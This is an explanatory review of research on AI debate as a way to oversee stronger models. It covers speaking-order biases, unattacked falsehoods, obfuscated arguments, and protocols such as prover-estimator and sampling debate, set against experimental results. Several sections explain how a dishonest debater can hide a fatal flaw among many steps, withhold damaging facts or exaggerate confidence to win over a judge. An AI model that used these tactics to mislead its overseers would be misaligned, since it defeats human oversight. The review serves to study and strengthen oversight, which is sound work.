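In feature debate, more rounds can only show the judge more true facts. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models debaters who make mistakes. With three yes-or-no propositions, there are eight possible positions, one of which is true. Each argument rules out some positions. For example, "If the trial was blinded, the drug works" rules out the two in which the trial was blinded and the drug doesn't work. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the nearest remaining one. At each step, a debater is chosen at random to argue, and the debate continues with a fixed probability.

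If the debaters accept only valid arguments, they never rule out the truth, and the most argumentative strategy is best at finding it, however long the debate. If they sometimes accept an invalid argument, they may rule out the truth by accident, and more argument can then take them further from it. In long debates with such errors, less argumentative strategies that can end in stalemate do better.

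This danger is probably smaller in AI debate than in Handfield and colleagues' model, because nothing in the model can restore a position that has been ruled out. In a framework like Dung's, a later reply can defeat a bad argument and restore the position that argument attacked. The model's debaters also want to hold true beliefs without changing their minds, rather than to beat each other. When they care little about truth or often make errors, their best strategy is often not to argue at all. Debaters in a zero-sum game don't have that reason to stay silent, but they still have a reason to withhold facts that would damage their case.

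### Speaking order in experiments

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which predates the study on human and AI judges, compared two ways of taking turns. In sequential debates, the second debater sees the first debater's argument before replying in the same round. In simultaneous debates, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The debates covered 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

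In sequential debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, and chance would seldom raise that number above 162.

However, the debater who spoke first also chose which side to defend, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of speaking order. Before choosing, that debater read a description of a judge whose opinions were meant to clash with its own, and the models often switched to the side this judge would favor. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and did not play that character. First speakers therefore often defended a view they did not hold, while second speakers had to defend the opposite view. Having the models swap places doesn't correct for this if both choose the same side when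 they speak first.

This matters because all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues had measured those beliefs with a consistency check, asking each model every question several times and in different words, and dropping any question on which a model's answers varied. Part of the second speaker's advantage may therefore come from belief, or from the merits of the position, rather than from speaking last. The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who was debating, in about 86% of sequential debates and 85% of simultaneous ones, so its own opinion may have mattered more than the speaking order or the debaters' skill.

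When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it more often rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The advantage of arguing for a believed position therefore did not come from arguments that looked better. This advantage may not help oversight, because a debater that believes a falsehood may have it too. Since these questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether belief or order made the judge less accurate.

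Human judges have favored the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a six-turn debate about a detective story and name the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so most sided with the first speaker in both cases. But the study used only four stories, and each was always debated in the same order, so the two stories in which the false accusation came first may have been more misleading.

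Liu and colleagues also varied speech length. Padding one side's arguments and adding a supporting reason moved judgments toward that side by an estimated 11 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

Order has a clearer effect in the looser kind of debate, which ends in a majority vote. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one discuss multiple-choice questions for four rounds. On questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed beforehand and the group settled on one of their answers, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy on all questions fell from 68.8% when the strong model spoke first to 66.4% when it spoke last. Only the first speaker in this setup answered before seeing anyone else's opinion. Telling the strong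 model to be less agreeable when it spoke last recovered almost half of its lost influence and most of the lost accuracy.

The effect of speaking order may fade over a longer discussion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. When a partisan agent spoke first, all the agents leaned toward its party early on. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

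These studies don't support a general rule about whether it is better to speak first or second. The second speaker gets an extra chance to reply, but the first can shape how the judge understands the rest of the debate. An overseer would have to measure the effect of speaking order for the particular judge and format.

### Remedies and their costs

Having both debaters write at the same time removes the second speaker's extra reply, but it makes the debate shallower. In three sequential rounds, a chain can reach six arguments, because each statement can answer the one before it. In three simultaneous rounds, it can reach only three, and the third comes in the last round, when neither debater can answer the other's closing statement.

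The judge still has to read one of the simultaneous statements first, so Carro and colleagues showed the judge each debate in both orders. This requires a second judgment but no new arguments. Reversing a sequential debate takes more work, because the replies would make no sense in a different order and the debaters have to start again. If the two orders produce different winners, the overseer at least knows that the result is unreliable.

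Choosing the order at random is easy and fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make an individual verdict more accurate. If the last speaker always won, random order would give each debater a 50% chance of winning whatever it argued, and a developer could not use the verdicts to reward honesty.

Other rules limit what a debater can do with the last word. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the closing rebuttals could reinterpret evidence but not introduce any. This stops a debater from saving new evidence for the end, but it also stops an honest debater from answering a late argument with a new document. If debates ended at random, as in Handfield and colleagues' model, the debaters wouldn't know who would speak last. But if the chance of continuing after each argument is 80%, one debate in five ends after a single argument.

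The most direct remedy for cutting a chain of arguments short is to let the debate continue until no new attack appears. But then the overseer can't say in advance how long a debate will take, and a losing debater has a reason to keep talking. Software can block exact repetition, but Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge has to recognize an old point in new words and decide when the debaters have stopped saying anything relevant. An opponent may also fall silent only because a good objection was too hard to find.

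Kovařík and Carey give an exact rule for stopping early when every fact is independent evidence and the debaters reveal their strongest facts first. Suppose two debaters argue for "yes" and "no", the odds stand at 16 to 1 for "yes", and three rounds remain. If the last fact for "no" cut the odds in half, three more facts can at most halve them three times, to 2 to 1. "Yes" will still win, so the debate can stop. The rule doesn't work for an objection such as a study's lack of blinding, which is not independent of the evidence it attacks. One such objection, raised late, could remove most of the reason for believing "yes".

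## What happens to a falsehood that nobody attacks?

A debate can end without either debater objecting to a false claim. Suppose the debater defending the drug also says that the patients in the trial were typical of people with the disease. This is false, because the clinics turned away severe cases. But the opponent argues only about the blinding, so the claim goes unchallenged.

### Accepted by default

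Nothing attacks D, so every set of arguments trivially defends it, even the empty set. A complete extension includes every argument it defends, so D belongs to every complete extension. Grounded, preferred and stable extensions are all complete, so D belongs to those too.

Adding D to the chain C → B → A changes the only complete extension from {A, C} to {A, C, D}. When B and C attack each other, the preferred extensions become {B, D} and {A, C, D}, and the grounded extension changes from empty to {D}. A judge who applies the most cautious of the four rules would withhold judgment on the blinding and the drug, and accept only D, the false claim about the patients.

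For an argument like D, being defensible just means being consistent. The debate gives the overseer one extra fact, that an opponent had the chance to attack D and didn't. How informative that is depends on why the opponent kept quiet.

In *Arguing with Doubt*, Müller (2024) observes that most semantics, or rules for deciding which arguments to accept, force people to accept unattacked arguments, and he proposes some that don't. One of his examples is the argument that it will rain next week because Alexa, a certified meteorologist, says so. If nobody attacks the claim that Alexa said this, a judge following the usual rules must accept it, and a recording of her forecast would add nothing. The recording becomes useful if the judge may doubt the claim without a reason to think it false. In the drug case, a judge with this freedom could ask for the clinics' enrollment records. But the judge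 would have to pick out D from what may be many other unchallenged statements. Müller cites a study of six collections of debates in which only 15% of the relations between claims were conflicts.

### Objections that might exist

Argumentation theorists can represent objections that may or may not be raised. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) defines an incomplete framework, in which some arguments are certain and others are uncertain. A completion is an ordinary framework containing all the certain arguments, any selection of the uncertain ones, and every attack between the included arguments. An argument is possibly accepted if a judge would accept it in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if a judge would accept it in all of them.

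Let E be the objection that the clinics turned away severe cases. If A, B, C and D are certain and E is uncertain, there are two completions, one with E and one without. D is in every extension of the completion without E and in no extension of the completion with it, so D is possibly but not necessarily accepted. In the original chain, A and C are necessarily accepted, because E doesn't affect them. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) explains that attacks can be uncertain too. For example, a judge may know that the auditor once worked for the manufacturer without knowing whether this discredits the audit.

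Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues, in *Verification in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, note that such frameworks can arise partway through gathering arguments, or when nobody can get complete information. A debate that stops after a fixed number of turns fits both descriptions. Mailly and Rossit suggest that a negotiating agent could switch to another offer once it can tell that no future argument would make its preferred one acceptable. A judge could likewise end a debate once no possible argument would change the verdict. But twenty uncertain arguments give more than a million completions, and Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, show that in almost all cases acceptance is significantly harder to decide than in a finished framework.

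A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to list the uncertain arguments. A judge who has listed E has already thought of asking about the patients. The judge could instead add a catch-all, "some objection that nobody has found", that attacks every claim. But then no claim is necessarily accepted, because in one completion the catch-all is present and unanswered. Possible and necessary acceptance also don't account for how likely it is that such an objection exists. To estimate that, a judge has to consider what might have kept the debaters from raising it.

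### Why nobody objected

Both debaters may believe D. If they are copies of one model, and the text it learned from described the patients as typical, the opponent has no objection to make, however large the reward for winning. Asking the model about the patients twenty times would give the same wrong answer. (How much weaker this makes the evidence from a won debate is a question for later.)

Or the opponent may know that D is false but have nothing to gain by saying so. For example, the opponent's best evidence may be a second trial in which the drug failed, with patients recruited by the same clinics. Raising E would then discredit both trials. The debaters can both stay quiet without agreeing to, because they are rewarded for winning, not for correcting the record. An error that doesn't affect the verdict may survive just because mentioning it would use up a turn.

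The rules of a debate can also leave errors unchallenged. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a format in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next. They introduced this rule to stop debaters from asking the same question forever, but it may also make a small error not worth pursuing.

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem with how judges score probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge awards the win to whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the debater who exaggerated wins 98% of the time, so debaters have a reason to hide small doubts. Their remedy is a scoring rule under which a debater does best, on average, by stating the probability it actually believes.

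Finally, the flaw may be too hard to find. Theorists have given this problem the most attention because it can arise even when both debaters know the conclusion is false.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. Such an argument has too many steps to check, and neither debater knows which few are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

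A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose the drug does not work, and a dishonest debater has to argue that it does. The debater picks a statement that neither side can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true, such as "the drug reaches the liver intact". The first step of the argument is that statement, and the second is that if the statement is true, the drug works. If the drug reaches the liver intact, only the second step is false. If it breaks down on the way, only the first is false, because logicians count an if-then statement as true when its first part is false. The debater can split each step in a similar way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps and exactly one is false, so checking a step at random would find it about one time in a thousand.

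Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published number with 2,048 binary digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by choosing some number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could also factor the number.

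A logical consistency check does about as well here as the honest debater. It can show that the two claims about X conflict with the result of the fast test, but not which claim is false.

A judge who distrusted every argument this long would also distrust some honest ones, which can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments about physics problems as trees of smaller claims. Around 30 claims covered less than half of each tree, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. They doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than running the test. But they were able to build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no easy way to distinguish these from honest arguments. They had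 not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The problem undermines guarantees that assume debaters with unlimited computing power, such as the result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, Bob can always work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted if he has unlimited computing power, but a real Bob may know that the total is wrong without knowing which half to blame. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust limited debaters only on what they could verify with their own computing resources. If the debaters can check every step, they could simply write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human checker look for errors.

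### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that limit and ask how little human judgment is enough. In their basic protocol, the first debater writes out every step of the argument, the second names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest second debater can find the error by redoing the work and seeing where the two versions differ.

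The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails because the dishonest debater has to write out the search for factors in checkable steps, rather than just assert that a range contains none.

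A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a researcher asking a model to review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If the second debater disputes this, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

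This version works well only if small changes in human answers have a small effect on the conclusion. If changing the probability of every human answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by less than Kε, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². The average of many people's answers is robust in this sense, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes is not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

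Both versions require a full written argument. An AI that submits a large change to a program would have to explain why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some arguments are too long for anyone to write out. Debate was originally appealing because the debaters could examine a few branches of such an argument and leave the rest unwritten.

### Making the liar find the error

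Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow one branch, but change who has to find a mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

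Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next in the direction she predicted. For example, suppose Bob gives a subclaim a 50% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. She splits it into smaller claims, and Bob's probabilities for those imply a 90% chance instead. Alice earns the difference, 0.4, multiplied by a weight that increases each round. The increasing weights let an honest Alice make up for earlier losses once Bob's errors are exposed.

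Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently reject her conclusion without locating the flaw by saying that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true but that one of them is certainly false. Alice then has to find a subclaim for which Bob's probability is wrong. She will most likely pick a true one, for which Bob is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, Bob will be off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing.

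Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low if she often answers incorrectly, and who needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The guarantee has several limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, not for each question.
- Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes.
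- The bound on Bob's computing power grows more than eightfold with each subclaim that Alice adds per round, so she can use only a few.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him requires knowing the true answers. Whether training would find such a Bob is a question for experiments.

Some honest arguments also lose. If a true claim depends on many subclaims all being right, Bob can defeat it by giving each of them a slightly low probability. An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. The judge can't tell unstable honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and neither kind succeeds under this protocol. Unstable arguments therefore don't help a liar, but they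 can make the overseer miss a true answer.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors on the July 2026 revision. They also co-authored the next protocol.

### Sampling the subclaims

In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, Bob no longer has to estimate how likely any subclaim is. A debate works as follows:

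1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob has two options. He can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument.
3. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong.

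Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Each paper is a subclaim, and she says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most half of all the papers really do, so she has misdescribed at least one sixth of them. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one at random from the two thirds she counted as support, and the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4.

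If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misdescribed paper is enough to reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the rules, he can win without checking them by pointing out how sensitive the argument is.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, the same number ρ that appears in the definition of stability. Each subclaim has a weight of zero or more, and any set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The number ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the subclaims.

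When 66 of the 99 papers are counted as support, Alice's conclusion fails only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. When only 50 are counted as support, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob's chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the probability of catching a false claim over d rounds is at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

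The table compares three arguments, each with three rounds of splitting and 99 subclaims per split. Checking the entire lowest level of any one argument would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims.

| What the conclusion requires | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and Alice says 66 are true | 17 | about 4 | about 64 |
| A majority, and Alice says 50 are true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
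| All 99 | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first row, a false claim loses at least one debate in 64, on average. A single win for Alice is therefore weak evidence, but an overseer can repeat the debate. After 191 independent debates, the overseer has a 95% chance of catching a false claim at least once. This takes 191 human judgments, far fewer than 970,299. In the last row, sampling has no advantage over checking everything.

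Obfuscated arguments belong in the last row, because every step has to be true. If Alice presented the 1,024 steps of the liver argument as one list, ρ would be 1,024, and Bob would object. If she instead split it in half ten times, ρ would be only 2 at each split, so Bob might have no grounds to object. But his chance of reaching the false step would still be 1 in 1,024, and the overseer would need thousands of debates to be confident of finding it.

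In this protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable argument has a strategy that wins every time, whatever Bob does. An honest Bob can follow the same procedure against any Alice, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. In these respects, the guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate.

### A limit on any protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's answers to questions but not a description of how they arrive at them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, such a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58. The 191 debates above are about three times that minimum.

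The proof uses the fact that, however the checker chooses which small claims to show people, there is a set of claims that it will probably never reach and that would reverse the conclusion if they were false. The checker sees almost the same thing whether those claims are true or false. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help and can question Alice freely.

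Some methods for checking computations avoid this limit, but they require access to the code that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply them to human judgment. They leave open whether partly relaxing the black-box assumption would help.

### What remains open

Many questions may have no stable argument that a debater can find. A mathematical proof, for example, usually fails if any step is wrong. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and leave less precise claims to prover-estimator debate. It is harder to see what to do about a decision that requires dozens of uncertain judgments to all be right. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to verify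 in this way. They also point out that experts often trust a conclusion because of long experience, which they can't break down into steps a layperson could check.

The protocols also depend on the person who judges the last small claim. The theorems about prover-estimator debate and sampling define the right answer to that claim as whatever the person says. If people consistently misjudge some kind of evidence, debaters trained this way will learn to agree with them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether a protocol could withstand human errors on some of the questions.

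Even occasional mistakes by the judge matter when a debate has to run many times. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. An overseer who rejected her answer after a single loss would therefore usually reject it even when she was honest.

Errors that both debaters share are a separate problem. If Alice and Bob both give D a 95% chance of being true, Alice has little reason to pick it in prover-estimator debate, because she sees no mistake in Bob's figure. Sampling does better, because Bob may pick D without doubting it, and the person who judges it at the end may know about the clinics. But D has to be on Alice's list. Suppose she says that the drug works if most trials found an improvement, and lists only the trials. Then D, the claim that the patients were typical, is not one of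 the subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify that the right answers to the subclaims would settle the original claim. But a person who also takes it for granted that trial patients are typical would approve Alice's list, and Bob would never reach D by sampling from it.

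## Do experiments show that an adversary adds anything to simpler checks?

A debate gives a judge several kinds of help at once. The judge sees a stronger model's answer, hears arguments for each side and the replies to them, and may learn facts from a source that only the debaters can read. The debaters also use more computing power than a single model would use to answer the question. An experiment that compares debate with no help can't show which of these helped the judge.

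To isolate what the opponent contributes, an experiment has to compare debate with a baseline that gives the judge the same facts, uses about as much computation, and presents both sides without replies. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the drug example, a consultant would argue A, and nobody would raise B. Double consultancy adds a second model, which argues for the other answer without seeing the first one's argument. The second consultant may point out that the trial was unblinded, but the first can't respond with the audit because it never reads the objection.

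Matching computation exactly is difficult, so *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a one-sided rule. Researchers can conclude that discussion helps only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much computation, and they can rule out a benefit if a baseline that used no more did just as well. Reading counts as computation too. Suppose five models each answer a question, then read the other four answers and answer again. Together they write ten answers and read twenty. If the question is as long as an answer, the same amount of computation could produce twenty independent answers, so a fair comparison is with a vote among twenty answers, not five.

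### Debates about hidden stories

The best-known positive results come from debates about a story that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), where people served as debaters and judges, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. These gains include the effect of everything the judges learned about the story, so they don't isolate the effect of having an opponent.

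Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But on the tasks where the judge could see everything, debate had no consistent advantage over a judge that answered the question without one.

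Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) introduced double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and came closest to isolating the effect of the replies. They used 433 questions about stories the judge could not see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had retrained on earlier human verdicts because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

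| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | a case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | a case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | both cases, with replies | 77% |

Letting judges hear both cases without replies closed seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. The other two points may come from training rather than replies, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge, either because the debaters did it badly or because the judge ignored it.

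Having an opponent during training made a clearer difference. A model with eight billion parameters was trained to debate copies of itself, with the judge's confidence as its reward. Judge accuracy rose by four points during training, although the training never used the correct answers. The consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge accepted their answers about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

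Debaters and consultants developed different habits in training. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though this figure is uncertain, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When Arnesen and colleagues switched to a different judge, the debaters who had done well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one judge. Assertion and repetition may be less persuasive when an opponent is quoting evidence. An opponent may therefore improve the arguments that a model learns to make, even if the opponent's replies do little to improve any single verdict.

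### Code and puzzles that the judge can see

An overseer can often see all of an AI's work and still be unable to tell whether it is right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates in this setting. The debaters wrote programs or solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one colored grid into another. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The debaters didn't have to defend assigned answers, and the judge could find both answers right or both wrong.

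Debate did worse than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either method in nearly every case. The worst results came from coding debates in which the GPT-5 models defended two separate programs. The judge approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, 39% after double consultancy and 30% after seeing only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters who keep answering each other's objections give the impression that at least one of them must be right.

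Better arguments helped debate on the puzzles. When the GPT-5 debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the best, judge accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% for debates about a single answer. Accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only comparison that debate won. The result fits with the finding that training debaters helps judges more than training consultants does.

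*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Elasky and Nakasako wrote with Naman Goyal three months later, is more favorable to debate. It attributes the February coding result to faulty tests rather than credulous judges. One task asked for a series of values from one date to another, "inclusive". For 1 to 10 January that means ten values, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote sensible code and the judge approved it, but the code failed the test, so the approval counted as a mistake. A review found problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Elasky and colleagues argue that such flaws hurt debate most, because a critic gains by pointing to a faulty test that the code will fail. Faulty tests may explain part of the coding result, but they don't explain why the arguments also failed to help on the puzzles, where an answer is right only if the whole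 grid matches.

In the May experiments, one model proposed an answer and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from a harder version of ARC-AGI. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
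|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points, within chance |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first three pairs, but not in the last two. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judges in the first three pairs nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, where it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

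The gains came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement. Removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairs. The experiments support using a critic, but they don't show that judges learn much from watching an answer survive criticism.

Debate's gain over consultancy also depends on the judge's strength and instructions. In the first pair, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the judge with a model as strong as the proposer. It fell to 7.3 when they kept the original judge but removed its instructions to distrust the proposer. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because consultancy scores rose while debate scores stayed about the same.

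The gains might come from the extra computation, but adding a second consultant did not reliably help on the two Qwen pairs, and it made the weaker pair worse. In this version, though, each consultant defended an answer it had chosen, and both might have chosen the same one. Neither was assigned to find faults, so the comparison tests whether more advocacy helps, not whether the judge needs to hear the other side.

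In the three successful pairs, the judges that saw a critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. An overseer who trusted the critic could skip the judge and use those verdicts directly. The judge matters when the critic might be dishonest, but the critics in these experiments had not been trained to win debates or mislead judges.

### Letting the judge check a few facts

In a small experiment with Llama models, a judge that couldn't read the debaters' source did worse when allowed to check some of their claims, even though checking seems safer. The sources were written descriptions of three fictional continents, with 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of a model with 70 billion parameters debated each question three times, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. To check a claim, the judge could ask another copy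 whether the text supported it.

| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side wins, 70-billion judge | Wrong side wins, 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Some errors came from the fact-checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't say whether it was disputed, so the checker should have replied that the text didn't address the point. It answered no, which made an honest debater look unreliable. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The larger judge was more prone to the first problem and the smaller one to the second.

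With 20 questions, the larger judge made no errors in 39 debates, so checking may do harm only when the judge does little of it. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues didn't have to choose what to check, because software marked every accurate quotation. The Llama experiment had no condition without a debate, so it can't show how much the opponent contributed. It does show that a judge can reach worse verdicts despite having more true information.

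### Answering critical questions

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models could defend their own reasoning. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. After a model chose what to do and explained why, another model identified the type of argument in the explanation, such as an argument from consequences. The theory of argumentation schemes gives standard critical questions for each type, such as how likely the consequences are. The first model then answered these questions, and two judge models scored whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

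About 18% of the defenses failed on at least one measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 each failed about half the time and together accounted for two thirds of all failures, while GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time. In nearly all the failures, the reasons were relevant and believable but not sufficient. These defenses were no shorter than the others but used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps".

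Only 2.1% of the scored defenses contradicted or abandoned the original argument, and these made up 12.4% of the cases in which an answer to a critical question lacked sufficient grounds. A check for contradictions would therefore have missed most of the weak defenses. Henselmans and colleagues also report that the same models failed coherence tests in related work on moral decisions, so a model can evidently defend a verdict well without keeping its verdicts coherent across cases.

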